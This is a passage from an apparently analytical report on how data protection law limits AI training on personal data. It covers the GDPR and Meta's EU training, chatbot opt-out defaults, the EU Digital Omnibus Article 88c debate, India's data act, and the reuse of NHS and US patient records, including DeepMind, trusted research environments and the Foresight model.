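The second step is necessity. Regulators should look at how much personal data the company wants and ask whether a less intrusive method would serve the purpose just as effectively. If a model trained without personal data would do, the personal data is unnecessary. Developers can use scaling laws to argue that they pass this test, because each extra batch of text lowers the loss a little, so a smaller collection never works quite as well. The EDPB adds that the amount must be proportionate, and cites an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who wrote that mere usefulness to the company is not enough. But it gives no figure, and it is hard to see how a regulator would derive one.

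In the third step, the company weighs its interest against the woman's. Much depends on whether she could reasonably expect the use. The EDPB would consider whether her comments were public, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether she knows the comments are online. Mentioning the use in the privacy policy is not enough to show that she could expect it. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests given the scale of the data use, especially when the user was a child.

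A company that seems to be failing this balancing test can add safeguards, but they count in its favour only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with invented ones, leaving time between collecting data and training on it, and letting people object without giving a reason. A language model learns about as much from a comment with an invented name as from the original, so replacing names is almost no burden to a developer.

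The company also has to respect purpose limitation, which the EDPB left out of its analysis, noting only that regulators should assess it. This principle protects old data more than new conversations. The woman wrote her comments to talk to other patients, years before anyone proposed training a chatbot on them, so Meta would need to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. For new conversations, a chatbot company can mostly avoid this problem by announcing training as a purpose before she types anything.

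Her comments also reveal her health, so the GDPR's ban on using health data applies to them. The Court of Justice has held that when a company collects a mixed set of data and cannot separate the sensitive items, the ban covers the whole set if even one sensitive item lacks an exception. Applied strictly, this would rule out training on almost any large collection of posts. The exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public" applies only if the person clearly and deliberately addressed the general public. A comment on a public page might qualify, but a question to a chatbot would not. The EDPB did not analyse this either, so it left open how the rule that could have stopped the most training applies.

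Finally, the company must tell her its plans and let her object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, she can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A company relying on legitimate interest has good reason to make objecting easier than this, because a simple form strengthens its case in the third step. Most people will not fill in the form, so the company can avoid asking permission and still lose little data.

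An objection achieves far less after training, because it does not change the finished model. The EDPB accepts that personal information can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model is not automatically anonymous and users' rights may still apply to it. In serious cases, regulators can order a company to delete a model. But if a company trains a model unlawfully and can then demonstrate that it is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it. A user's objection is therefore most effective before training starts, when the user is least likely to know about the training.

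### Meta's European posts

Meta's plan to train on European users' public posts was the largest test of these rules. In May 2024 Meta told those users that training would start on 26 June. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries, and Meta paused the plan in mid-June at the Irish regulator's request. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), Meta then worked with the Irish and other authorities, improved the right to object, and added technical measures to remove identifying details.

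On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would begin training AI on its users' data on 27 May. The plan covered public content from adult users, including profile pictures, comments, reviews and activity in public groups. It also covered their conversations with Meta's own AI, according to the later judgment, published by the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Meta notified users in the app or by email, Mondaq reports. They had six weeks to object, until 26 May, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025). People without an account, whom friends may have mentioned in public posts, would not have received a notification.

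The consumer association sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. Hamburg's data protection commissioner also opened urgent proceedings, hoping to keep Germans' data out of training for at least another three months (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected the association's application on 23 May, four days before the start date.

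The judges accepted legitimate interest as the legal ground. On necessity, they found no milder method that would have worked as well for Meta, as the scaling argument would predict. In balancing the interests, they counted in Meta's favor that the posts were already public, that Meta removed some identifying details, and that users could object or make their posts private. They also read the ban on sensitive data narrowly. Where a post revealed sensitive information about someone other than the poster, they held that the ban applied only once that person asked for its removal. The association also lost its argument under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services.

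The ruling is final, but the court made it in summary proceedings, which are meant for quick, provisional decisions. It doesn't bind courts in other countries, and the Court of Justice has not considered its reading of the sensitive data ban. Still, it was enough for Meta to begin training on 27 May and for Hamburg's commissioner to drop the urgent proceedings. An urgent injunction is harder to win once training has started. In August 2025, another German appeal court refused a Dutch foundation's request for one because the matter was no longer urgent.

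The law delayed Meta's training on its users' data by about eleven months. It also led to better de-identification and an easier way for users to object. But some of the limits that Meta advertised in 2025 were already in its 2024 plan, before the pause. That plan excluded private messages and the accounts of users under 18, and it included an objection form.

The delay didn't reduce the amount of data Meta could use, either. Meta kept storing public posts throughout the pause, so when training began it could use another year's worth in addition to those it would have used a year earlier, except posts that had been deleted or whose authors had objected. Such a delay can still matter to a company racing to release its next model, and competitors already training on European web pages and chats faced no similar pause.

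### What chatbot companies ask of their users

Chatbot companies have more control over permission because they write the terms before the conversation takes place. Until August 2025, Anthropic generally trained on consumer chats only if users agreed. That month it announced that it would train on them unless users declined. The change covered new and resumed conversations, including coding sessions, on its free and paid individual plans. Existing users saw a prompt with the switch allowing training already turned on. Anthropic would keep users' data for up to five years if they left the switch on, and for 30 days if they turned it off.

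This moved Anthropic to the default that its main competitors already used. OpenAI's terms at the time let it train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless the users changed a setting, and Google treated conversations with its Gemini app similarly. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Companies revise these terms often, so the 2025 settings are a better guide to the general pattern than to any one company's current terms.

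Anthropic's change fits the two-firm game fairly well. A company that asks for opt-in while its rivals use opt-out gets much less conversation data, and it gains little if users don't choose a chatbot for its privacy terms. Opt-out was already lawful, so Anthropic didn't need to break a rule to make the change. But the decision could also have had other causes, such as a growing need for coding sessions to train on, so it is only suggestive evidence about competition.

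Business customers got much better terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all excluded their accounts from training by default. A law firm that pays for a thousand accounts can read the contract, has clients' secrets to protect, and can switch to another provider. In effect it refuses on behalf of a thousand people, as a hospital can for its patients. The companies honour that refusal without a regulator intervening.

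Users who opt out after their data has been used for training face the same limit as those who object under the GDPR. Anthropic said in 2025 that turning off the training setting would keep stored chats out of future training runs but would not remove them from runs already under way or from finished models.

No company seems to have published the share of users who refuse to let it train on their data, and refusal rates for similar choices vary widely. At most 2.1% of website owners refuse training when they have to switch on the refusal themselves, but 64% of Americans who saw Apple's tracking prompt refused. Apple made people choose between two equally prominent answers, whereas a training setting that is on by default requires no choice. The refusal rate in chatbot settings is therefore probably closer to the website figure, although a prompt that interrupts the user should lead to more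 refusals than a setting in a menu.

Even a high refusal rate would only slightly reduce the total amount of training text, as long as chats supply a small part of it. Refusals matter more in later training, where developers use chats to learn what people ask for and which answers they reject. But several million conversations may be enough for that, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would still have that many if half of them refused.

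### The fight over Article 88c

Companies that rely on legitimate interest still run a legal risk, because a court or regulator can disagree with how they weighed their interests against users' rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reduce that risk in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

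In return, the proposal would have given users an unconditional right to object, which is stronger than the ordinary right under Article 21 (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). Barczentewicz, whose institute had supported Article 88c, describes the two parts as a bargain.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded on 10 February in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). They considered the article unnecessary because the EDPB had already accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes justify AI training. They did not strictly oppose it, as noyb's *Digital Omnibus* acknowledges. According to PPC Land, they wanted the text to refer explicitly to the three-step test if lawmakers kept the article. They also found it unclear whether the unconditional right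 to object would always apply.

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, then dropped the article from its compromise text of 15 April. Agence Europe reported the decision under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A draft in May moved most of the Commission's wording into a recital, an explanatory passage that is not itself binding, and deleted the unconditional right to object. The article returned about six months after the Council had dropped it, once Ireland had taken over the Council's presidency in July. In September Schrems warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

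Several governments objected. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology. The Council nevertheless agreed its position on 21 October, with the article now numbered 88 bis, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, but Germany's reported complaints were about issues such as cookies and trade secrets. noyb's *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) lists Germany as a supporter of the AI article.

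| Text | Legitimate interest for AI | Right to object |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Possible, case by case | On grounds of the person's own situation |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Confirmed in Article 88c | Unconditional |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Mentioned in a recital | As today |
| Council position, October 2026 | Confirmed in Article 88 bis | As today, whatever ground the company uses |

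So companies got back what they stood to gain from the Commission's bargain, but users did not. Users did make a small gain, since the ordinary right to object normally applies only to processing on certain legal grounds, and KIberblick reads the Council's text as extending it to all AI uses. noyb sees no gain, and says the safeguards in the article would apply even without the article.

The main disagreement is about whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's. KIberblick thinks so, because the weighing is part of the legitimate interest ground that the article refers to. According to noyb, the article would presume that the company's interest wins, even for data that people entered decades ago or that concerns people who never used the service. KIberblick's reading follows more naturally from the reference to the existing ground, but the authorities asked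 for an explicit mention of the three-step test because a bare permission invites noyb's reading. If noyb is right, the article would matter most for old archives, since people least expected that data to be used for training.

The Council's rule on sensitive data is narrower. It would allow such data in a training set only if it got there incidentally. Companies would have to delete it when they found it or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The May draft expressly excluded from this exception anything users type into a deployed system. Under a rule like that, a chatbot company could not use the exception to train on the woman's questions about her symptoms, although separating them from millions of other chats would be difficult.

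None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree, according to Ströbele Romero. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says she will not compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, a conservative, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They must work through more than 1,500 amendments before Parliament can negotiate with the Council.

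The article would change little about day-to-day collection at a company like Meta, which is already training on its users' data. The benefit to Meta would be that lawsuits are less likely to succeed. Schrems argues that it would mainly help the companies that have already gathered the most data, most of them American. That seems right for user data, because the article would not give a European start-up the twenty years of posts that Facebook holds.

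### A law without legitimate interest

Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, companies need consent to process personal data unless the processing is on a closed list of "legitimate uses", which Darapaneni and colleagues locate in section 7. The act has no general ground of legitimate interest. The list includes state benefits, court orders, medical emergencies, disasters and employment. It also covers data that someone volunteers for a specified purpose, as when a customer gives a pharmacy her number to get a receipt. Training a general-purpose model is not on the list, and the pharmacy could not later add it as a purpose for her number.

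Consent under the act also covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. In the act's own example, a patient agrees to give a telemedicine app access to her phone contacts, but her consent doesn't cover them because the app doesn't need them to provide care. A chatbot company could try to get around this by stating "training our models" as a separate purpose and asking for consent to that. It would then need a clear affirmative action from each user, so a switch already set to "on" should not be enough.

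However, the act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. If the woman lived in India, it would not cover her comments on a public Facebook page, and Meta could train on them without the weighing that the GDPR requires. Her chatbot questions, though, would have stronger protection than in Europe. Under such a law, a company that depends on private conversations could lose most of its users' data, while a social network would lose little.

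India's government issued rules in November 2025 that gave companies eighteen months to prepare for the main duties, so there is little evidence yet of how they will respond. India is still the better test of whether a closed list of legal grounds for using data can constrain AI training, because it has a very large number of chatbot users and companies would have to ask for their consent.

### When the company that made the promise is gone

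Terms of service are promises made by a particular company, and the data can outlast that company. Suppose an American company whose chatbot plays fictional companions goes bankrupt, and its users' chat logs are among the few assets a buyer would pay for.

American bankruptcy law allows a company to sell customers' personal data if the sale is consistent with its privacy policy. Otherwise, the court must appoint an ombudsman to examine the effect on customers' privacy before the sale. Because companies write their own policies, many reserve the right to pass data to a buyer. A user who told a companion chatbot about an illness would have accepted one company's terms but would have no say in who bought the record of that conversation.

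In Europe, purpose limitation would still apply after the sale, so a buyer that wanted to train a new model on the chats would have to show that this was compatible with people's reasons for having them. For American users, whether the buyer could train on their chats depends on the privacy policy, their state's law and any conditions the court attaches to the sale.

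## What have the rules on reusing patient records prevented?

Medical records are the strongest existing test of purpose rules. Health services keep them to treat people, the law in most rich countries restricts other uses, and developers cannot copy them from the open web. England has the longest public history of trying to reuse them. Its health service has twice planned to gather every GP's notes into one national database, but it cancelled the first plan in 2016 and shelved the second in 2021.

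### Two collections that never started

The 2013 plan, called care.data, would have linked GP notes to hospital records and supplied the linked data to outside organisations. *What actually happened with care.data?*, by medConfidential, a group that campaigned against the scheme, describes the attempts to inform patients. NHS England first planned to put a poster in each surgery, but dropped the idea when the Information Commissioner said it would not satisfy data protection law. It then sent out unaddressed leaflets, which never reached households that had opted out of junk mail. A poll afterwards suggested that only 30% of the public knew the scheme existed.

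Otherwise the law mostly favoured the scheme, since a 2012 act let the health service's data body require records from GPs without asking patients. Doctors and newspapers hindered the scheme more than the law did. Two days after officials promised that insurers would never use GP data, insurers published a report that drew on hospital records from the data body's predecessor. In February 2014 NHS England postponed the start from April to the autumn, citing concerns from the British Medical Association, the Royal College of General Practitioners and the patients' watchdog Healthwatch.

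NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) confirmed in January of that year that care.data had still collected nothing from GPs. In July 2016 Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the government on patient confidentiality, recommended a new opt-out for patients. NHS England closed care.data the same day, according to Digital Health's *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review* (2016). The official explanation, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Care.Data Canned* (2016), was that her model "goes further than the approach that was planned for care.data".

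Individual objections had much less effect. About 700,000 patients had told the data body not to pass on their records, but it ignored their objections until April 2016, according to The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared*.

The health service tried again on 12 May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a database of GP records with codes in place of names. medConfidential's *GP Data (for Planning and Research), 2021* says that GPs had seven weeks' notice and no official assessment of the privacy risks. The legal campaign group Foxglove threatened to sue, and the *Financial Times* reported its challenge. Ministers postponed the start to September on 8 June, then postponed it indefinitely on 19 July.

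The National Data Guardian listed four conditions that ministers set for restarting the programme. Patients must be able to opt out and have their data deleted even after an upload. Researchers must work on the records inside a trusted research environment, a controlled computer system that the data does not leave. The government must run a publicity campaign and clear the backlog of opt-outs. The programme was still paused in July 2023, according to Understanding Patient Data, an organisation that studies public attitudes to health data. The pause did not cover a separate GP collection for Covid research, which researchers later used to train an AI model called Foresight.

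In *NHS national data opt-outs* (2024), Tazare, Henderson and colleagues counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs in June 2021 alone. Ministers announced their first delay eight days into that month, so the full month's opt-outs cannot have caused it. The threat of a lawsuit and the press coverage are more likely causes, though the opt-outs probably helped turn a short delay into an indefinite one. No judge ruled on either scheme.

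### What the opt-outs achieved

Since May 2018, the national data opt-out has let patients in England stop the use of their confidential information for research and planning. It does not cover anonymous information. The counts below come from medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026), Tazare and colleagues, and Hutchings (2023), in *Questions of trust?*.

| Date | People opted out | Share of patients |
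|---|---|---|
| 2016 (earlier version of the opt-out) | 1.23 million | 2.2% |
| 31 May 2021 | 1.68 million | 2.8% |
| 30 June 2021 | 3.02 million | 5.0% |
| October 2023 | 3.3 million | 5.4% |
| March 2025 | 3.46 million | 5.6% |

Even the highest opt-out rate leaves more than 94% of patients in the data. By the original Chinchilla formula, losing 5.6% of a collection raises the data-dependent part of a model's error by about 1.6%. Medical research loses little statistical power either. Tazare and colleagues considered a hypothetical study with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of patients opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did.

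They worry more that people who opt out may differ from people who stay in. This could create false links between diseases, which researchers would have no way to correct. medConfidential replies that such warnings are always hypothetical, and that projects looking for this harm rarely publish when they find none. The disagreement matters most for rare diseases, where a few refusals could remove much of the evidence.

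The opt-out rate also understates how many people object. In a May 2026 survey of 1,279 UK adults, Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* found that 27% thought they had opted out, while the official rate was 5.62%. Another 36% did not know they could opt out. If everyone who thought they had opted out had done so, the data-dependent part of the error would rise by about 9%, which is still small.

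Many objectors also used the wrong form. To stop notes leaving a GP surgery, a patient needs a "type 1" opt-out, which is separate from the national opt-out. In 2021 the health service clearly signposted only the national opt-out, according to medConfidential, so the number of national opt-outs nearly doubled while the number of type 1 opt-outs rose by about a quarter. The opt-outs put pressure on ministers, but many would not have kept the person's own notes out of the database.

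Opt-outs also rose in 2026. Palantir, an American data analysis company, has a £330 million contract to run the Federated Data Platform, which connects hospital and planning data across the health service. In August the health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs in a letter that about 60,000 more people had opted out over four months, and linked the rise to mistrust of Palantir (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). The increase was about 0.1% of the population. The letter also gave the opt-out rate before 2021 as below 1%, which does not match Tazare's figure of 2.77%.

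But in June another minister had told the UK Parliament (2026) that the national opt-out does not currently apply to the platform. Stanciuc's *Palantir NHS data platform* (2026) reports that 44,000 people had instead filed objections under data protection law by the end of September, and that NHS England had said it would respond. The contract has a break clause, so the objectors' best chance may again be to change ministers' minds.

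### 1.6 million records and no fine

While care.data was stalling, one London hospital group shared its records without any national scheme. On 29 September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust signed an agreement with Google covering work by DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function).

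According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google* (2024), in October the trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million people who had visited its hospitals or had blood tests in its laboratories over the previous five years. A live feed added to these records until September 2017. They covered admissions, tests and results, and some included notes in clinicians' own words. The patients did not know about the transfer. The trust did not ask for their consent or apply for section 251 support, which allows health bodies to share confidential records without consent.

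DeepMind designed the app with invented data and tested it on real records. Google said the tests used 200 to 300 patients' data, while the regulator wrote in its letter that the data of all 1.6 million had been processed, and the judges did not need to decide which account was correct. The agreement entitled the companies to use the data for more than direct care. In November 2015 a health service ethics committee approved a separate DeepMind project to predict kidney injury with machine learning, but DeepMind did not pursue it.

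On 3 July 2017, the ICO announced that the trust had broken data protection law and that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way (*Royal Free*, 2017). Inside Privacy reports that the ICO also rejected the trust's argument that testing the app counted as direct care, and found that the trust had not shown it needed so many records.

At the time, the ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000, which would have been about 31 pence per patient. It imposed no fine and let Streams keep using the data while the trust fixed the problems, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The trust bore these duties because the ICO treated DeepMind as a processor acting on the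 hospital's instructions, as DeepMind (2017) stressed in its response. By July 2019 the ICO accepted that the trust had met all its requirements, according to Royal Free London.

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone in the transfer. English law allows one person to sue for a group only if all its members have "the same interest", so each of the 1.6 million needed a realistic chance of winning. The judges therefore tested the claim of an imaginary member with the weakest case, whose record held only trivial details of a brief visit that the patient had already made public. They found that this claim would fail, so the High Court dismissed the whole case in May 2023. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024 and said that such group claims are "always going to be very difficult to bring" (quoted in Evans, 2024, *Representative actions for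 mis-use of private information*).

The appeal judges noted that patients might still sue individually if they were not too late. Few people would pay a lawyer to do that for a small sum. The rules did not stop the transfer or cost DeepMind money, although the publicity gave other hospitals a reason to be more careful.

### What the European permit allows

The EU has chosen to license the reuse of health records instead of relying on hospitals to refuse it. Its European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on reuse apply only from 26 March 2029. Those for genetic data and clinical trial data apply from 2031.

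Under the regulation, a company that wants records applies to a national health data access body and must state its purpose and the data it needs. The body normally has three months to decide, and can take three more. A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once. The applicant gets anonymous data, or coded data if it can show that anonymous data would not be enough. It must work in a secure system and can take out only results that identify nobody.

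The permitted purposes include public health, official statistics, teaching, and scientific research in health and care. The regulation expressly counts training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, as part of that research, provided the aim is to benefit people such as patients and clinicians. A tool that detects the woman's rare disease earlier would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a general chatbot trained on medical notes to improve its performance would qualify, and access bodies in different countries could decide differently.

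Whatever the applicant offers, the regulation bans using the data to make decisions that harm a person, refuse someone insurance or a job, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco or illegal drugs.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. But an opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued, so a developer could keep using a record for years after the patient objected. Member states may also override opt-outs when a public body, or someone working on its behalf, needs the data for an important public purpose and cannot get it another way in time.

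The system may well give developers more data. Today a hospital can refuse a company simply because it doesn't want the trouble. Under the system, an access body checks each project against a purpose rule that is stricter on paper, and once it issues a permit, the hospital has to supply the records. The likely constraints are delay, fees and the secure system, and the secure system matters a great deal to a developer who wants to take a trained model away.

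### America's route through de-identified records

The main federal health privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors. It generally requires a patient's written permission to sell identifiable records, but it does not apply to de-identified records.

Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify a record in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and small geographical areas, as long as it does not know that what remains could identify the patient. Or it can have a statistical expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA then no longer restricts sharing or selling the record, even to train a chatbot, and gives the patient no right to object. European law would still treat many of these records as personal data.

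*Dinerstein v. Google* showed how hard it is to challenge the reuse of patient records. The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google several years of adult patients' records to develop software that predicts medical events. The hospital had removed names but left in treatment dates and free-text notes. HIPAA allows research data to include some dates if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone. Matt Dinerstein, a patient there in 2015, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could match the dates against location data it collects from phones.

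A trial judge dismissed the case in 2020. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Dinerstein could not sue because he had not shown any concrete harm. He did not claim that Google had tried to identify him, which Google's contract forbade. Neither this court nor the one in *Prismall* decided whether the sharing was lawful. Both cases failed because it is hard for patients to sue over losing control of their records when they cannot show further harm.

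DeepMind also used American records for work it had once planned to do in London. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind described a model that predicted acute kidney injury up to two days ahead. They trained it on de-identified records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. If the trouble over the Royal Free played a part in that choice, the English rules changed whose records trained the model but did not stop DeepMind from building it. DeepMind may have had other reasons, such as the size of the dataset.

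American patients who want to limit sharing of their identifiable records also face practical obstacles. In *They said I could opt out of sharing my health data*, Rosenblat (2026) describes trying to opt out through a major hospital and MyChart, an app patients use to see their records. The attempt involved a notary, staff who gave wrong information, and a hospital that would not follow its own policies. Rosenblat's companion guide, *All my best tips on how to opt out of data sharing* (2026), adds that patients who are told they can opt out often get no instructions.

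This sharing is largely between hospitals and clinics, which is different from giving records to an AI developer. But some consent forms that Rosenblat describes also ask patients to agree to AI training, and doctors can turn away patients who refuse. Shira Fischer, a Boston physician, refused to let a clinic record her child's speech therapy and use the recordings for training. The clinic would not change the form or hold the appointment, so she found another therapist.

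### What a surgery has that a website lacks

A GP practice that refuses to share its patients' notes can keep them out of AI training data because the notes normally stay within the health service and its suppliers, whereas another site may already hold a copy of a patients' forum's posts when the forum refuses a crawler. England also had 6,587 GP practices in 2021, so a developer that wanted all their notes would have had to persuade each practice or wait for a national scheme.

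Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each GP practice is legally responsible for the records it holds, and that its partners decide what to share. Ali, a trainee GP, describes confidentiality as a value that medical schools instil in every doctor. GPs had professional reasons to resist care.data, since they would have had to face patients whose confidential information they had shared. A forum's operator has no comparable duty and may be glad to sell its users' posts.

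The Royal Free had custody of its patients' records and a duty to protect them, but these safeguards were not enough because it also wanted the app. The University of Chicago similarly wanted the models its records would help to build, and it received a licence to use them. Permits are meant to guard against such interests by having someone with no stake in the project judge it first. Section 251 offered that in England, but the trust never applied, and nobody outside noticed until the data had been transferred.

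The national schemes failed partly because officials had to announce them, which gave doctors, journalists and patients weeks or months to object. Public notice before any data moves may therefore be as important as the permit itself. Website owners usually have neither, and learn that a crawler has visited by reading their server logs afterwards.

These protections depend on who controls the records, and governments can change that. A Health Bill introduced in May 2026 would create a Single Patient Record for England, combining GP, hospital, mental health and social care information. Ali warns that it would move control from clinicians to politicians. She also cites the health charity Medact, which says that analysts in some areas have been told to load GP data onto local versions of the Palantir platform without the practices' explicit consent. A single national record would make care easier,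 especially in emergencies, but a developer seeking the data would need to persuade only one organisation.

### Patients who bring their own records

A developer does not need a hospital's permission if patients supply the records themselves. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT where American users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. That is over 140 times the number of people in the Royal Free transfer, although a question about a headache contains far less information than a hospital record.

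OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations in its health area. In the same month, Anthropic began letting American subscribers connect their medical records and made a similar promise about the health data they share. These promises are stricter than the companies' usual opt-out terms for consumers. The reason is probably commercial, since people are less likely to connect their records to a service that may train on them.

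The promises do not cover everything patients share. If someone pastes a discharge letter into an ordinary chat, the ordinary terms apply, including whatever default they set for training. Many people will do this because they started asking questions there long before the health features existed. A company can also change its terms, as Anthropic did in 2025.

HIPAA gives patients a right to a copy of their records, but it usually does not cover a chatbot company that receives the copy from a patient, because the company is neither a healthcare provider nor a hospital's contractor. The patient is then protected mainly by the company's own promise, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce as a matter of consumer deception, and by some state laws, such as one in Washington that requires consent for many uses of health data.

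European law is stronger here, since under the GDPR's ban on using health data a chatbot company would normally need the user's explicit consent. That consent is easier to get from someone seeking advice about a worrying symptom than from a patient filling in a research form. OpenAI left the EU and the UK out of the launch of ChatGPT Health, so European users got it later, if at all. But OpenAI had promised not to train on ChatGPT Health conversations, and Europeans could still type their symptoms into the ordinary chatbot.

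Sharing a record this way also affects people who never agreed to it. The woman with the rare disease may upload her full history to ask what a test result means. Her GP's notes could mention that her mother had the same condition, or that her brother has refused a genetic test. If the GP had sent those notes to a developer, the GP would have had to consider the family's confidentiality too. The woman has no such duty, and the developer asks only for her permission, through the chatbot's settings.

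## Do trusted research environments hold when researchers want to train a model?

In a trusted research environment (TRE), approved researchers log in to the custodian's system and analyse records there instead of receiving a copy. The European Health Data Space will require this arrangement. Researchers have mostly used TREs to produce tables and charts. A trained model is much larger, and nobody can read it to see what it contains.

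### How the controls work

British TREs usually organise their controls around the Five Safes, a framework from the Office for National Statistics, which lets researchers use its confidential data. Suppose a university team wants to use GP records to study the disease that the woman in the small town has.

| Control | Question | What happens in the team's case |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A panel reads the proposal and compares it with the purpose for which the custodian holds the records |
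| Safe people | Will these researchers behave properly? | The team takes training, and its university signs a contract |
| Safe data | Do the records hold more detail than the project needs? | The custodian replaces names with codes and leaves out irrelevant fields |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent misuse? | The team works on the custodian's computers and cannot copy the records |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | A checker reviews each file before it leaves |

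Each control partly makes up for weaknesses in the others. Removing names does not hide the identity of a patient with a rare disease, so the team has to work in a locked system. The system does not stop a researcher from looking up a neighbour, so the custodian vets researchers and can ban their university.

The output check, sometimes called an airlock, catches mistakes in what the team takes away. If a table shows one patient aged 10 to 19 with the disease in a district, someone who knows the family could identify her and read her other results from the same row. The checker would ask the team to merge age groups or delete the cell. This is slow, but a trained person can do it because a table is short and every number in it has a stated meaning.

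In an ordinary TRE, the team can still open the patient table and scroll through it. OpenSAFELY, a platform that researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built in 2020 to study COVID-19, prevents this. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that supply GPs' software. Researchers who want to know how often the rare disease leads to kidney failure write a program and test it on invented patients. The platform then runs the program on the real records, and staff check the resulting table before releasing it. The platform also publishes the programs, so outsiders can see what each team asked.

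Trusted research environments work well when the answer is a number. They suit AI training less well, because developers usually want to look at the cases a model gets wrong, and the finished model would still have to go through the output check.

A purpose rule also limited research on OpenSAFELY. The platform's permissions originally covered only COVID-19 research, so researchers who wanted its GP data for other studies had to wait. By June 2025 its oversight board had fewer publications to report because interest in the disease was fading, and everyone was "very keen" for NHS England to finish the permissions for other work, according to board notes from OpenSAFELY (2025).

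### A model trained on 57 million patients

Another group went ahead without waiting for wider permission. In 2020 the health service began collecting coded GP records under emergency directions, for COVID-19 purposes only. According to medConfidential's (2025) complaint to the ICO, the collection covers the coded history of every patient in England except those who had opted out at their surgery. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that promotes research on health data, coordinated a consortium of universities that linked this collection to hospital and other records to study COVID-19 and heart disease.

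In 2023 researchers at University College London and King's College London began a project called Foresight within that consortium. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. For the woman with the rare disease, the events might be a GP visit, a blood test, a referral and then a diagnosis. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the model trained on more than 10 billion events from about 57 million people, or about 175 events per person, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023.

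The researchers reasoned much as frontier developers do. Their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), give the recipe for such models as "Big Data x Expertise x Big Compute" and cite a well-known paper on scaling laws. A footnote adds that the data was available only for COVID-19 research. The researchers also wanted data on the whole population so as to include patients whom smaller datasets miss. In pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*, one of them said national data let the model represent minority groups and rare diseases, "which are often excluded from research".

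The safe setting seems to have worked. Foresight was trained inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the model stayed there with the records. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but that Meta received no patient data. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing without access to the data or the model. Even the project's harshest critics do not allege that anyone took records out.

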